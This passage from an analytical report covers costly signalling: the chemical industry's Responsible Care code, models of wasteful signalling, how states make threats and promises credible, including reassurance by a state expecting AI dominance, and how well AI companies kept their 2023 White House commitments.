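It is often hard to tell afterwards whether firms overcomplied to encourage regulation or to prevent it. Even if regulation follows, they may have tried to prevent it and failed, and the rules might have been stricter without their efforts. Looking at which firms supported the rules is more informative, because pre-emption usually serves an industry's shared interests, whereas Denicolò's explanation depends on a conflict between firms.

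Some firms may have reason to do less than they would like. If the efficient firm in Denicolò's model had no advantage over its rival, regulation would reduce its profit from 100 to 90 even if the clean technology were cheap, so it would gain nothing by revealing the low cost. The problem is worse if regulators set each plant's limit according to what they think it can afford. A firm that wants to cut emissions by 10 tonnes, and can do so cheaply, may worry that the regulator will then require 20. It might cut only 5 tonnes and say that going further would be expensive. A firm's effort can therefore make it look either more or less concerned than it is.

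### The chemical industry's common code

Firms sometimes promise extra effort as a group. The best-studied example is Responsible Care, which the main trade association of American chemical manufacturers set up in 1989. The industry's reputation had collapsed, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between companies, so a careful firm could do little to protect its reputation by itself.

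Nash compared the codes of several American trade associations and found them in industries that people thought lacked self-control, could not be trusted or were inherently unsafe. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of Responsible Care by 2000.

Every member of the American association had to adopt the programme, which included more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain activities but set no targets for results. For example, members had to keep reducing waste, but a firm could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Firms assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the assessments. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled a member for failing to meet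 the requirements.

King and Lenox considered two possible effects of a common code. Members might improve faster by sharing useful methods and putting pressure on those that lagged behind. But the code might also make all members look equally responsible, creating a pooling equilibrium that allowed poor performers to relax.

The study used the Toxics Release Inventory, a database of chemical releases that American factories must report to the government. The sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. The study weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

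Larger and better-known firms were more likely to join, as were those that concentrated on chemicals. These firms had the most to gain from a better reputation for the industry. But firms that polluted more than similar firms were also more likely to join, so membership was a poor sign of good environmental performance.

Joining did not seem to help either. The next table shows how much faster emissions fell per year after 1989 than before, in percentage points. The four rows are different estimates from the same data. Those with fixed effects adjust for lasting differences between firms or plants.

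| Estimate | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| Firms, with fixed effects | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| Plants | 13.1 | 5.7 |
| Plants, with fixed effects | 19.3 | 10.7 |

In every row, the difference between members and non-members is statistically significant. King and Lenox concluded that members were improving no faster than before the programme. The firm-level estimates fit that conclusion, but the plant-level estimates suggest that members did speed up, though by less than non-members. When they measured each firm's emissions relative to those of similar firms, members again improved more slowly, but the difference was not significant with fixed effects. The industry reduced its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so slower improvement did not mean that members were getting dirtier.

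The comparison has other weaknesses. If members reported their emissions more carefully than non-members did, they would look dirtier than they were. The programme might also have led non-members to improve by drawing attention to them, which would make members look worse by comparison.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for a more basic problem, that firms chose whether to join. Firms that found it hard to reduce pollution might have joined to get help, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. The fixed-effects estimates avoid some of this bias but depend on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also doubted the output ratios that King and Lenox had used to estimate changes in plant size, because a plant whose output had fallen by 20 per cent might report 0.8, 8 or 80.

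The solution used the fact that firms joined the programme as a whole, with all their plants. Pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, might make its owner more likely to join, which would also enrol the owner's plant in Louisiana. The Louisiana plant's membership should then have little to do with conditions in Louisiana. The method fails if cleaning up one plant makes it easier to clean up another, but statistical tests can partly check for this.

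A working paper covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that membership in the programme did not reduce pollution per employee on average. A small group of plants improved because of the programme, but a much larger group got worse. Some estimates showed an average increase, but its size varied with the method, so the safer conclusion is that the programme failed to reduce pollution.

If membership in Responsible Care didn't lead to cleaner plants, its purpose may have been to prevent regulation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a study by Givel, who used the association's confidential documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort with that aim. An article in the trade magazine Chemical Processing acknowledged that the programme might have begun as a defence against "an avalanche of regulation" but praised its later requirements for auditing. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua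 study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the criticism by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify members' compliance with a new security programme.

Outside checks would address the weakness that King and Lenox identified. They contrasted the chemical industry with American nuclear power, whose industry body had twice passed its own assessments of members to the government regulator. The regulator then carried out inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need informed outsiders who can impose penalties. The comparison is only suggestive, because the nuclear industry also had fewer firms and less competition.

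### Choosing what to report

If a code lets firms choose what to improve, they can also choose what to report. Suppose a firm tracks five kinds of pollution, and each is independently as likely to rise as to fall. Even if the firm makes no effort, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will fall. The firm can then publish an accurate report about that one and leave out the others.

If observers know that a firm could have reported five measures and it reports only one, they should suspect that the other four got worse. A member of the public who reads that a factory has halved its use of a particular solvent can't make this inference without a list of the other chemicals the factory uses.

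Responsible Care could be checked against the Toxics Release Inventory because factories had to report their figures even when they were unflattering. King and Lenox also used only chemicals that had been on the list throughout, so changes to the list could not be mistaken for an improvement. They observed that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Where no such inventory exists, outsiders may have only the evidence that a firm chooses to give them.

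### How much of the gain is lost

Even a signal that works can be wasteful. Frankel and Kartik measure waste as the share of the gain from being recognised that goes into signalling, and they derive a simple formula for it in a broad class of signalling problems.

In these problems, a sender of type θ gains sθ^β when observers recognise its type, and a signal a costs it D(a)/θ^σ, where s is the stakes and D(a) is the signal's difficulty. The same signal costs a higher type less, so θ is closer to ability than to concern. The exponent β measures how steeply the reward rises with perceived type, and σ measures how quickly the cost of signalling falls as type rises. If β is 2, for example, seeming 1 per cent better raises the reward by about 2 per cent.

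Let A(θ) be the signal that type θ sends in the separating equilibrium. The cost of signalling slightly more must equal the extra reward, so

D′(A)A′(θ)/θ^σ = sβθ^(β−1).

The lowest type is zero and sends no signal. Multiplying both sides by θ^σ and adding up from that type gives

D(A(θ)) = sβθ^(β+σ)/(β + σ).

Dividing by θ^σ gives the sender's cost, and dividing again by its gain, sθ^β, gives the share it loses:

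β/(β + σ).

In the textbook case, β and σ are both 1, so the sender spends half of its gain on signalling. This share doesn't depend on the stakes or on how difficult signalling is. For example, if s is 1 and a unit of signal costs 1/θ, a sender of type 4 gains 4 and sends 8 units, which cost 2. If each unit costs twice as much, the sender sends 4 units and still spends 2.

This matters for safety because the measures themselves may prevent harm. Making every safety test twice as expensive would halve the amount of testing without saving the developer anything. A better way to reduce waste is to choose signals that are much easier for higher types than for lower ones. If σ were 3 instead of 1, the sender would lose a quarter of its gain rather than half. Frankel and Kartik suggest redesigning exams this way, to increase able students' advantage rather than make the exams harder for everyone.

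Under other cost structures, the share of the gain that is wasted can depend on the stakes, as in the safety-spending example. In one of Frankel and Kartik's examples, large signals cost all types nearly the same, and the wasted share rises from half towards the whole gain as the stakes increase. In another, high types have a cost advantage that grows with the size of the signal, and the wasted share falls from half towards a third.

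Competition for a single prize makes signalling more wasteful. Suppose N developers compete for a contract that will go to whichever seems best. Types are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a unit of signal costs 1/θ. A developer with type θ wins if all N − 1 rivals have lower types, which has a probability of θ^(N−1). Its expected gain therefore has an exponent β of N − 1, and the share it loses is

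(N − 1)/N.

When two developers compete for a contract, each loses half its expected gain to signalling, and when five compete, each loses 80 per cent. If the contract is worth 100 and there are five developers, one with type 0.8 has a 41 per cent chance of winning and spends 33 on signalling. The five together spend 80 on average. As the number of competitors grows, total spending approaches the full value of the contract. Offering several contracts instead of one reduces the waste, because a developer then gains less from seeming slightly better than its nearest rival.

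Signalling can still be worthwhile if people make good use of the information it reveals. Frankel and Kartik consider employers who invest more in workers they believe to be able. If β and σ are both 2, society is better off under separation than pooling only if the standard deviation of ability is larger than its average. A regulator that used safety effort to decide where to send inspectors would face a similar trade-off. If developers differed little in their concern for safety, learning about the differences would hardly be worth the resources spent on signalling.

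### When exaggeration protects other people

Frankel and Kartik's measure counts only the sender's losses, but extra safety effort can also protect other people. In the two-type safety-spending example, the more concerned developer loses 0.086 by making 0.414 units of extra effort. If each unit of extra effort is worth more than 0.207 to the public, the public gains more than the developer loses.

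Exaggerating by x costs the developer x²/2, so the exaggeration is worthwhile if each unit is worth at least x/2 to the public. In the version with a continuum of types, a developer with concern 2 exaggerates by 0.84, so each unit must be worth at least 0.42. Since exaggeration never reaches k, a value of at least k/2 per unit makes every type's exaggeration worthwhile.

Exaggeration can be worthwhile overall and still go too far, because each extra unit of effort costs the developer more than the last. If a unit is worth w to the public, the best effort for society is θ + w, an exaggeration of w. When w is 0.3, the two-type exaggeration of 0.414 does more good than harm, but an exaggeration of 0.3 would be better. When w is 1, an exaggeration of 0.414 is too small.

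This makes the choice of equilibrium more important. The next table compares three equilibria when concern is equally likely to be 1 or 2, k is 1 and each unit of effort is worth 1 to the public. The figures are averages per developer, relative to the case where observers already know everyone's concern. Reputation does not affect the totals because observers' estimates are correct on average in each equilibrium.

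| Equilibrium | Efforts | Public benefit | Cost to developers | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-cost separation | 1 and 2.41 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Pool at 2 | 2 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Separation with a required effort of 3 | 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The intuitive criterion leaves only the first of these, which does the least good. In the pool at 2, observers can't tell which developer is more concerned, but the less concerned developer does twice as much as it would otherwise. A regulator that mainly wanted to prevent harm might therefore prefer an uninformative industry norm to a signal that identified the concerned developers. The table doesn't count the benefits of identifying them, such as better-targeted inspections, which could reverse the ranking.

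Even the better equilibria fall short of the socially best efforts, which are 2 and 3, for a net gain of 0.5. Signalling can make up for some of the harm that developers would otherwise ignore, but it puts uneven pressure on them, and in the least-cost equilibrium the developer that most needs to do more doesn't change its behaviour.

### When visible work replaces hidden work

These calculations assume that extra visible effort, such as publishing a test report, adds to a developer's other safety work. But the same people may have to do both, and much of the other work is hard for outsiders to see. An engineer who fixes a fault before release, for example, may leave no public trace.

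Extra visible work reduces total protection when it displaces hidden work that is worth more to the public. Suppose a unit of visible work is worth 1 to the public, a unit of hidden work is worth 3, and each extra unit of visible work takes staff away from half a unit of hidden work. The public then gains 1 and loses 1.5 for each extra unit of visible work, so an extra 0.414 units reduces total protection by 0.207, before counting the cost to the developer.

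Displacement also affects what observers can learn from visible work, because more concerned developers mind the lost protection more. In this example, an extra unit of visible work reduces protection by 0.5, which is a loss of 0.5 to a developer with concern 1 and a loss of 1 to a developer with concern 2. Suppose staff costs stay the same and observers respond to the extra unit by raising their estimate of the developer's concern from 1 to 2. If k is 1, the higher estimate is worth 1 to either developer, so the less concerned one gains 0.5 overall and the more concerned one gains nothing.

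The single-crossing condition is now reversed, since the less concerned developer is more willing to do visible work. Observers who understood this would take more visible work as a sign of less concern. Those who overlooked the hidden work would reward the less concerned developer and also make the public less safe.

Members of Responsible Care may have improved more slowly partly because the codes rewarded firms for adopting management practices rather than reducing emissions, which could have diverted staff time from cutting emissions. But weaker outside pressure or the kind of firm that joined could also explain the slower improvement, and emissions data do not show how staff spent their time.

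Judging firms by results would reduce the incentive to neglect hidden work, because lower pollution counts in a firm's favour however the firm achieves it. This is practical for daily emissions, but King and Lenox did not use serious accidents to measure performance because such accidents happen too rarely to provide much information about a particular firm. When the main danger is a rare disaster, observers may have to rely on visible effort, even though it can crowd out more useful work.

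## Paying now or paying for a broken promise: signals of intent between states, 1997 to 2026

Visible safety work may show that a developer is concerned today, but it doesn't commit the developer to anything next year. Outsiders may care more about what the developer will do later, so it may try to reassure them with a promise. Governments have the same difficulty getting each other to believe their threats and promises, because no court can reliably make them keep their word. Political scientists have therefore studied what makes such commitments believable.

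### When the cost falls

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to show that they mean what they say. They can pay a sunk cost, which their country bears whatever it does later, or tie their hands by arranging to pay a cost only if they break their word. Mobilising troops is a sunk cost because it costs money at once. A public threat ties a leader's hands if voters would punish the leader for backing down, a penalty known as an audience cost.

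In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this creates a greater risk of war because leaders who have made backing down damaging to themselves are less likely to do it.

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying the difference between signalling and commitment, which scholars had often confused. In the safety-spending example, suppose that reputation is worth 1 per unit this year and nothing next year. A developer that spends 2.41 this year reveals that its concern is 2, so observers can predict that it will spend 2 next year. A contract could secure that level of spending from a developer with a concern of only 1. That developer would save 0.5 by cutting its spending from 2 to 1, so a penalty above 0.5 would keep it at 2. Observers would then know how much the developer was going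 to spend without knowing how much it cared about safety.

Real actions often combine the two mechanisms. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilisation costs money whether or not war follows, but also improves a country's chances in a war, which makes fighting more attractive. Bluffing became possible in a model with both effects.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2021) added two mechanisms by classifying costs by when they are incurred and whether later conduct can change them.

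| Mechanism | When the cost falls | Does later conduct change it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Building a nuclear base to defend an ally |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Maintaining the base |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the state pays only if it breaks its word | A public threat |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, the state recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Building bomb shelters, which make a war less costly |

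Instalments can be as large as the initial payment. Quek put the cost of maintaining a NATO base with 20 warheads at about $260 million a year, compared with $384 million for building storage for such weapons at existing airbases. But a government may be able to stop paying, and observers will then count on the later payments only if it has bound itself to make them.

Reducible costs may explain why some fairly cheap actions seem to impress an opponent. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. This did little to help the United States win a war, but it reduced the losses a war would bring. Shortly before proposing a settlement, the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, received a report that American hospitals were preparing for casualties. He also received reports that American forces had moved to a higher alert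 and that an intervention in Cuba was imminent, so it is hard to say how much the hospital report mattered.

Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and judged whether it would carry out the threat. The signal had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. At a cost of 10, all four mechanisms made the threat more believable than a costless one, but at a cost of 2, only the reducible cost did.

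This last result is odd, because the reducible and tied-hands costs gave the country identical incentives. In the reducible version, it paid 2 in advance and got 2 back if it carried out the threat. In the tied-hands version, it paid 2 only if it backed down. Either way, backing down left it 2 worse off. Respondents therefore seem to have given extra weight to money already paid, which the theory doesn't justify. They were members of the public judging a threat between imaginary countries, so the result may not apply to governments or to promises of good behaviour.

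### Taking a risk to gain trust

Two countries that do not want to attack each other may still build up their forces, because neither can be sure of the other's intentions. Each build-up then makes the other country more afraid. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and some think uncertainty about intentions makes it almost inescapable.

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) showed that costly signals can offer states a way out of the security dilemma. Kydd developed the model further in a 2005 book, and *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out a simple version of it. In each of two rounds, two states choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each knows whether it is trustworthy but not whether the other is. The table gives the payoffs in the second round.

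| | Trustworthy state | Untrustworthy state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits a cooperative rival | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| Its rival exploits it | −1 | −1 |

The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by α, which measures how important the first round is compared with the second.

An untrustworthy state never cooperates in the second round. A trustworthy one cooperates if it thinks its rival is at least 50 per cent likely to be trustworthy. Suppose each side initially puts that probability, t, at 20 per cent. Without further information, two trustworthy states would refuse to cooperate, and each would get 0 instead of 2.

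They can do better if trustworthy states cooperate in the first round and untrustworthy ones don't, so that first-round cooperation proves good intentions. A trustworthy state that expects others to behave this way gets a total of α(3t − 1) + 2t by cooperating at first and αt by refusing. An untrustworthy state gets α(2t − 1) + 2t by cooperating at first, because it can exploit its rival's trust later, and 2αt by refusing.

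The next table gives these payoffs when t is 20 per cent.

| Importance of first round α | Trustworthy: cooperate | Trustworthy: refuse | Untrustworthy: cooperate | Untrustworthy: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.32 |

At 0.3, the first round matters so little that an untrustworthy state would cooperate to win its rival's trust. At 0.8, it matters so much that even a trustworthy state won't take the risk. Only at 0.5 does first-round behaviour reveal the type. In general, the types separate when

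2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

Some value of α meets this condition whenever t is above zero, however low. This is Kydd's main reply to pessimists, who argue that signals of good intentions are always either too easy to send to be credible or too risky to send. But the range of such values narrows as trust falls, from between 0.40 and 0.67 when t is 20 per cent to between 0.10 and 0.11 when t is 5 per cent.

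Kydd's condition for reassurance is that trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The payoffs above meet this condition because, in the first round, a state of either type loses α by cooperating if its rival does not. If the rival does cooperate, a trustworthy state gains α by cooperating too, while an untrustworthy state gives up α by not exploiting its rival.

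Spending money alone would not reveal a state's type here, because a trustworthy rival's cooperation in the second round is worth 2 to either type, so both would spend equally to win its trust. To signal effectively, a state has to give up something that only an untrustworthy state wants. Yoder and Haynes mention cutting military investment or switching to defensive technology, both of which are a greater sacrifice for a state that hopes to expand.

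Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory. As the theory predicts, players with good intentions recognised each other best when the first round was of intermediate importance, but the effect was much smaller than expected. Even under the best conditions, players remained quite uncertain about each other after cooperating, and pairs of well-meaning players often failed to cooperate. Low initial trust also made cooperation much harder, although in theory it should only mean that the first round has to be less important. Signals like these can reduce mistrust, but perhaps much less reliably than the model implies.

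### A state that expects to become dominant

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply signalling theory to the possibility that the United States develops AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks well before other countries do. Some writers think this could give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way in every important matter indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible. But other governments might fear it enough to start a war to prevent it, so the United States could benefit from convincing them that it would not use the advantage to threaten their survival.

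The model has two players. State A may become dominant, and State B is its rival.

1. Chance determines whether A is restrained or aggressive. Only A learns which, and it then chooses a signal of size m.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack ends the game and costs each side c.
3. If B has not attacked, A gains a decisive advantage and either exploits it or refrains.

If A exploits its advantage, B loses V_B, which is more than c. If A refrains, B gets 0. An aggressive A gains V_D from exploitation, and a restrained A gains nothing.

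The table shows what an aggressive A receives under each of Quek's four mechanisms. A restrained A receives the same, but with zero in place of V_D.

| Outcome | Sunk cost | Instalment cost | Tying hands | Reducible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks | −c − m | −c | −c | −c − m |
| A exploits its advantage | V_D − m | V_D − m | V_D − m | V_D − m |
| A refrains | −m | −m | 0 | 0 |

In the numerical examples below, c is 10, V_D is 50 and V_B is 100.

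### Why spending in advance reveals nothing

A sunk cost cannot distinguish a restrained A from an aggressive one. If it could, a restrained A would pay m and B would trust it, while an aggressive A would pay nothing and B would attack it.

- The restrained state ends up with −m. Without the signal it would get −c, so it pays only if m is no more than c.
- The aggressive state gets −c. If it paid m as well, B would trust it, and it could exploit its advantage later and get V_D − m.
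- Since m is no more than c, V_D − m is at least V_D − c, which is greater than −c. The aggressive state would therefore copy the signal, and B could not treat the signal as proof of restraint.

In the example, a restrained state would give up at most 10 to avoid an attack. An aggressive state would give up as much as 60, because it would both avoid the attack and gain 50 from domination. A similar difficulty arose in the safety-spending example when the less concerned developer had much more to gain from a good reputation.

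Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since A pays them whether or not it exploits its advantage. Patell and Guest add that future payments may be too small to matter. If AI makes A far richer, a sum that looks large today could become trivial.

B therefore has to rely on what it already believed. It expects to lose 100 if A is aggressive and nothing if A is restrained, so it attacks if it thinks the chance that A is aggressive is above 10 per cent. A needs no signal if B's estimate is below that, and no amount of sunk spending will prevent the attack if it is above.

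Heavy spending might even look suspicious. Suppose B is about to attack and A unexpectedly pays a large sunk cost to reassure it. An aggressive state would pay that much for a smaller chance of preventing the attack than a restrained state would, so under D1, B should infer that A is aggressive.

### A penalty that restrains both types

When A ties its hands, it pays m only if it exploits its advantage. An aggressive A then gets V_D − m from exploitation and 0 from refraining, so it refrains if

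V_D ≤ m.

If A would lose 60 by breaking its promise, for example, exploitation would leave an aggressive A with −10. Both types therefore make the promise and keep it. B still doesn't know A's type, but it has no reason to attack. This is a pooling equilibrium, but here pooling prevents war, and neither type loses anything by promising because neither incurs the penalty.

If the penalty were only 40, an aggressive A would still gain 10 by breaking the promise. It would be willing to make the promise too, so B would learn nothing from hearing it.

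Patell and Guest found one exception in which tying hands reveals A's type. An aggressive A might fear that its rivals would catch up if it left its advantage unused, and so lose r by refraining. The types then separate if r is at least c and V_D is no more than m − c. For example, with an r of 15 and a penalty of 70, an aggressive A that made the promise would get −20 by breaking it and −15 by keeping it. It would rather refuse to promise and lose 10 when B attacks. The refusal shows that A is aggressive, but it leads to war. If r were 5, A would make the promise and keep it, so B would learn less and both states would be better off.

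In practice, the penalty may be much smaller than the gain. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States benefited. Other governments punish a state through their later dealings with it, but a dominant state may no longer need their cooperation. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could make breaking a promise more politically damaging by requiring the president to consult it before using force. The effect would depend on how the law was worded. A bill introduced in 2014 might not have covered an attack with AI weapons, because it applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

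A reducible cost restrains an aggressive A under the same condition, V_D ≤ m, but A incurs it in advance and recovers it by behaving well. The United States could deposit assets with a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. The penalty wouldn't depend on voters or foreign governments being willing to impose it later. But if the third party returned the deposit after a fixed period, an aggressive state could wait until then to break its promise. Patell and Guest propose keeping AI chips in another country indefinitely while the United States uses them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if necessary, although a state powerful enough to dominate its rivals might be able to take them back.

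Another approach is to make exploitation impossible. Patell and Guest discuss AI systems that would refuse to help with such an attack, and weapons that could fire only in response to one. Rivals would need to confirm that these restrictions worked and that the United States had no secret systems without them. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse harmful requests reliably, even when they want to.

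The problem is easier if B doubts that A will ever become dominant. Suppose B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if so, a 50 per cent chance that A will obtain it. B then has reason to attack only if it thinks the chance that A would exploit the advantage is above 40 per cent, because only then does the combined chance exceed the 10 per cent threshold. This supports Patell and Guest's view that even weak reassurance may sometimes be enough. But some reassuring steps could increase B's fear of American dominance. For instance, B might take new rules for secret AI weapons as a sign that such weapons were close.

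### When intentions change

Signalling models usually assume that a player's type is fixed. But a government can get new leaders, and existing leaders can change their minds, perhaps because they have become more powerful. B may therefore believe that A is restrained today and still worry about what A will do once it is dominant.

Let p be the chance that a restrained A becomes aggressive before it gains the advantage. If B doesn't attack, it expects to lose pV_B, and if it does attack, it loses c. The signal therefore reassures B only if

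p ≤ c/V_B.

With c at 10 and V_B at 100, a signal can reassure B only if p is at most 10 per cent. At 15 per cent, B would expect to lose 15 by waiting and 10 by attacking, so it would attack even if it were certain that A was restrained at the time. If the chance of a change were 2 per cent a year, the cumulative chance would be 9.6 per cent after five years and 11.4 per cent after six. A signal could therefore reassure B if dominance were five years away, but not if it were six.

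This calculation assumes that a newly aggressive A would exploit its advantage. Patell and Guest apply it to tying hands, but there the assumption fails if the penalty is still at least V_D, because the penalty would then deter even an aggressive A. With a penalty of 60, a change of government would matter only if the new leaders valued domination at more than 60, so the 10 per cent limit would apply to the chance of such leaders coming to power.

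Changing intentions therefore weaken signals that reveal A's character more than they weaken penalties that make its character irrelevant. Regular diplomacy can help with signals by giving B recent evidence of A's intentions. To rely on a penalty, B needs to know whether it will still be available and large enough when A becomes dominant.

### Which assumption fits which situation

The result that sunk costs reveal nothing depends on how much a restrained state values peace. Patell and Guest assume that neither type gains anything from it. Suppose a restrained A gains b from peace, perhaps because it trades heavily with B, while an aggressive A still gains nothing. The restrained state would pay up to b + c to prevent an attack, and the aggressive one would pay up to V_D + c. If b is greater than V_D, some payments are worthwhile only for the restrained state. In the numerical example, if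 b is 70, any payment between 60 and 80 shows that A is restrained. If b is 30, a restrained state pays at most 40, which an aggressive one will match. The result therefore holds as long as an aggressive state would gain more from domination than a restrained one would from peace.

Kydd assumes that trustworthy states value peace more. In Yoder and Haynes's version, mutual cooperation is worth 2 to a trustworthy state and 1 to an untrustworthy one. But exploitation is also worth 2 to an untrustworthy state, so a sunk cost would not separate the types there either. The model also requires an early opportunity for exploitation that a trustworthy state can visibly pass up. Patell and Guest's State A has no such opportunity, because it cannot exploit B until it is dominant.

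If A's lead in AI grew gradually, A might have smaller opportunities to use it along the way. Leaving them unused could build trust, but only if they were valuable enough. In Yoder and Haynes's version, an untrustworthy state copies early cooperation whenever α, the importance of the early opportunities relative to the later one, is below 2t, where t is the probability B assigns to A being trustworthy. If t is 20 per cent, the early opportunities must therefore be at least 40 per cent as important as the later one. If they are only 1 per cent as important, an untrustworthy A would leave them unused and wait for the later one.

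Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that rising states find it systematically harder to reassure others than to show a willingness to fight. A rising state may cooperate today because other states can still punish it, so its cooperation is weak evidence of how it will behave when they can't. Threats are more informative because a state that is willing to fight now will be even more willing once it is stronger. Yoder adds that cooperation often leaves even an honest state more vulnerable, so honest states may hesitate to signal. He does not conclude that reassurance is impossible, and earlier models that Yoder and Haynes cite found that states could reassure each other while power was shifting.

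Kydd's assumptions therefore suit rivals that both expect to remain powerful and can start with moderately important agreements, such as limits on some of their weapons. Patell and Guest's assumptions suit a state that expects a sudden and lasting advantage far more valuable than anything it could seize today. A temporary advantage falls between these cases, because the state would gain less from exploiting it and a penalty might more easily exceed that gain.

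To judge a state's record of restraint, a rival should ask what the state could have gained by behaving badly. If a country could take valuable territory from a weak neighbour without much resistance but leaves it alone, that is some evidence that the country doesn't want to expand. If the neighbour has powerful allies, leaving it alone may show only that the country is afraid of them.

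## What AI developers' promises reveal, 2023 to 2026

AI developers have had less time than states to build a record of restraint, so outsiders often have to judge them by their promises. Since 2023, developers have promised to test their models, to set aside computing power for safety research, to stop work if their safeguards fell behind, and to give outside evaluators access. Like a state that ties its hands, a developer that makes such a promise is worse off mainly if it breaks it.

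Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that statements of commitment signal ethical intent only if developers that make them reliably behave better than those that don't. Rosenstock also notes that companies can send cheap signals without changing their behaviour, but may not be able to afford expensive ones in a competitive market.

The safety-spending example shows when a promise could reveal concern. Suppose that k is 1, that a developer promises an effort of a for next year, and that observers form their estimate of its concern when they hear the promise. Breaking it would cost the developer p on average. A developer with concern 1 gains 1 if the promise leads observers to think its concern is 2. It can then keep the promise, which lowers its payoff by (a − 1)²/2, or go back to an effort of 1 and pay p. It will choose the cheaper course, so the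 promise deters it only if

p ≥ 1 and (a − 1)²/2 ≥ 1.

To reveal motives, the promise must therefore carry a large enough penalty, p, for breaking it and require an effort of at least 2.41. If the promised effort is 2.41 but p is only 0.3, the less concerned type makes the promise, breaks it and comes out 0.7 ahead. If p is 5 but the promised effort is only 1.8, both types make the promise and keep it. The public then gets more effort but learns nothing about motives.

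p also depends on how likely outsiders are to discover a breach. If they discover one breach in ten, the developer must lose at least 10 from each discovered breach for p to reach 1.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour by attacking them (red-teaming), to share information about risks, and to protect model weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of a model. The other commitments covered rewards for people who report flaws, labels for AI-generated sound and images, public reporting, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

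The government set up no system for checking whether the companies kept these promises and no penalties for breaking them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check using documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers scored each company independently. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

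| Signed | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37%, Palantir 37% or 47%, Scale AI 37% or 40% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% |

The paper reports an average score of 53 per cent across companies, though it gives two figures each for Palantir and Scale AI. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent if Palantir met none of the three indicators, or 23 per cent if it met all of them.

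A low score does not prove that a company broke a commitment. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could have kept the others without publishing any evidence, and it might have had good reasons not to describe its security. High scores can also be misleading. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92 per cent, but half of the companies got the points automatically because they made no models that produced sound or images.

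Many of the promises were also easy to keep. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, because customers want this information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government. Some commitments were too vague to test properly. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

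Signing the commitments revealed almost nothing about how much a company cared about safety. Companies that cared had no reason to refuse, and those that didn't could sign to avoid standing out, since the document carried no penalties. The companies differed more in what they did afterwards, but their scores for this are also an imperfect guide to concern, because a company with a large reputational stake has more reason to publish evidence of its good behaviour. The six highest scorers were all large or prominent developers and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that had published advice on putting such commitments into practice.

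The scores also don't show whether the promises changed what companies did. A company that already tested its models would have earned the same points without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that, soon after making a commitment, companies report what they have done to meet it and whether they would have done it anyway.

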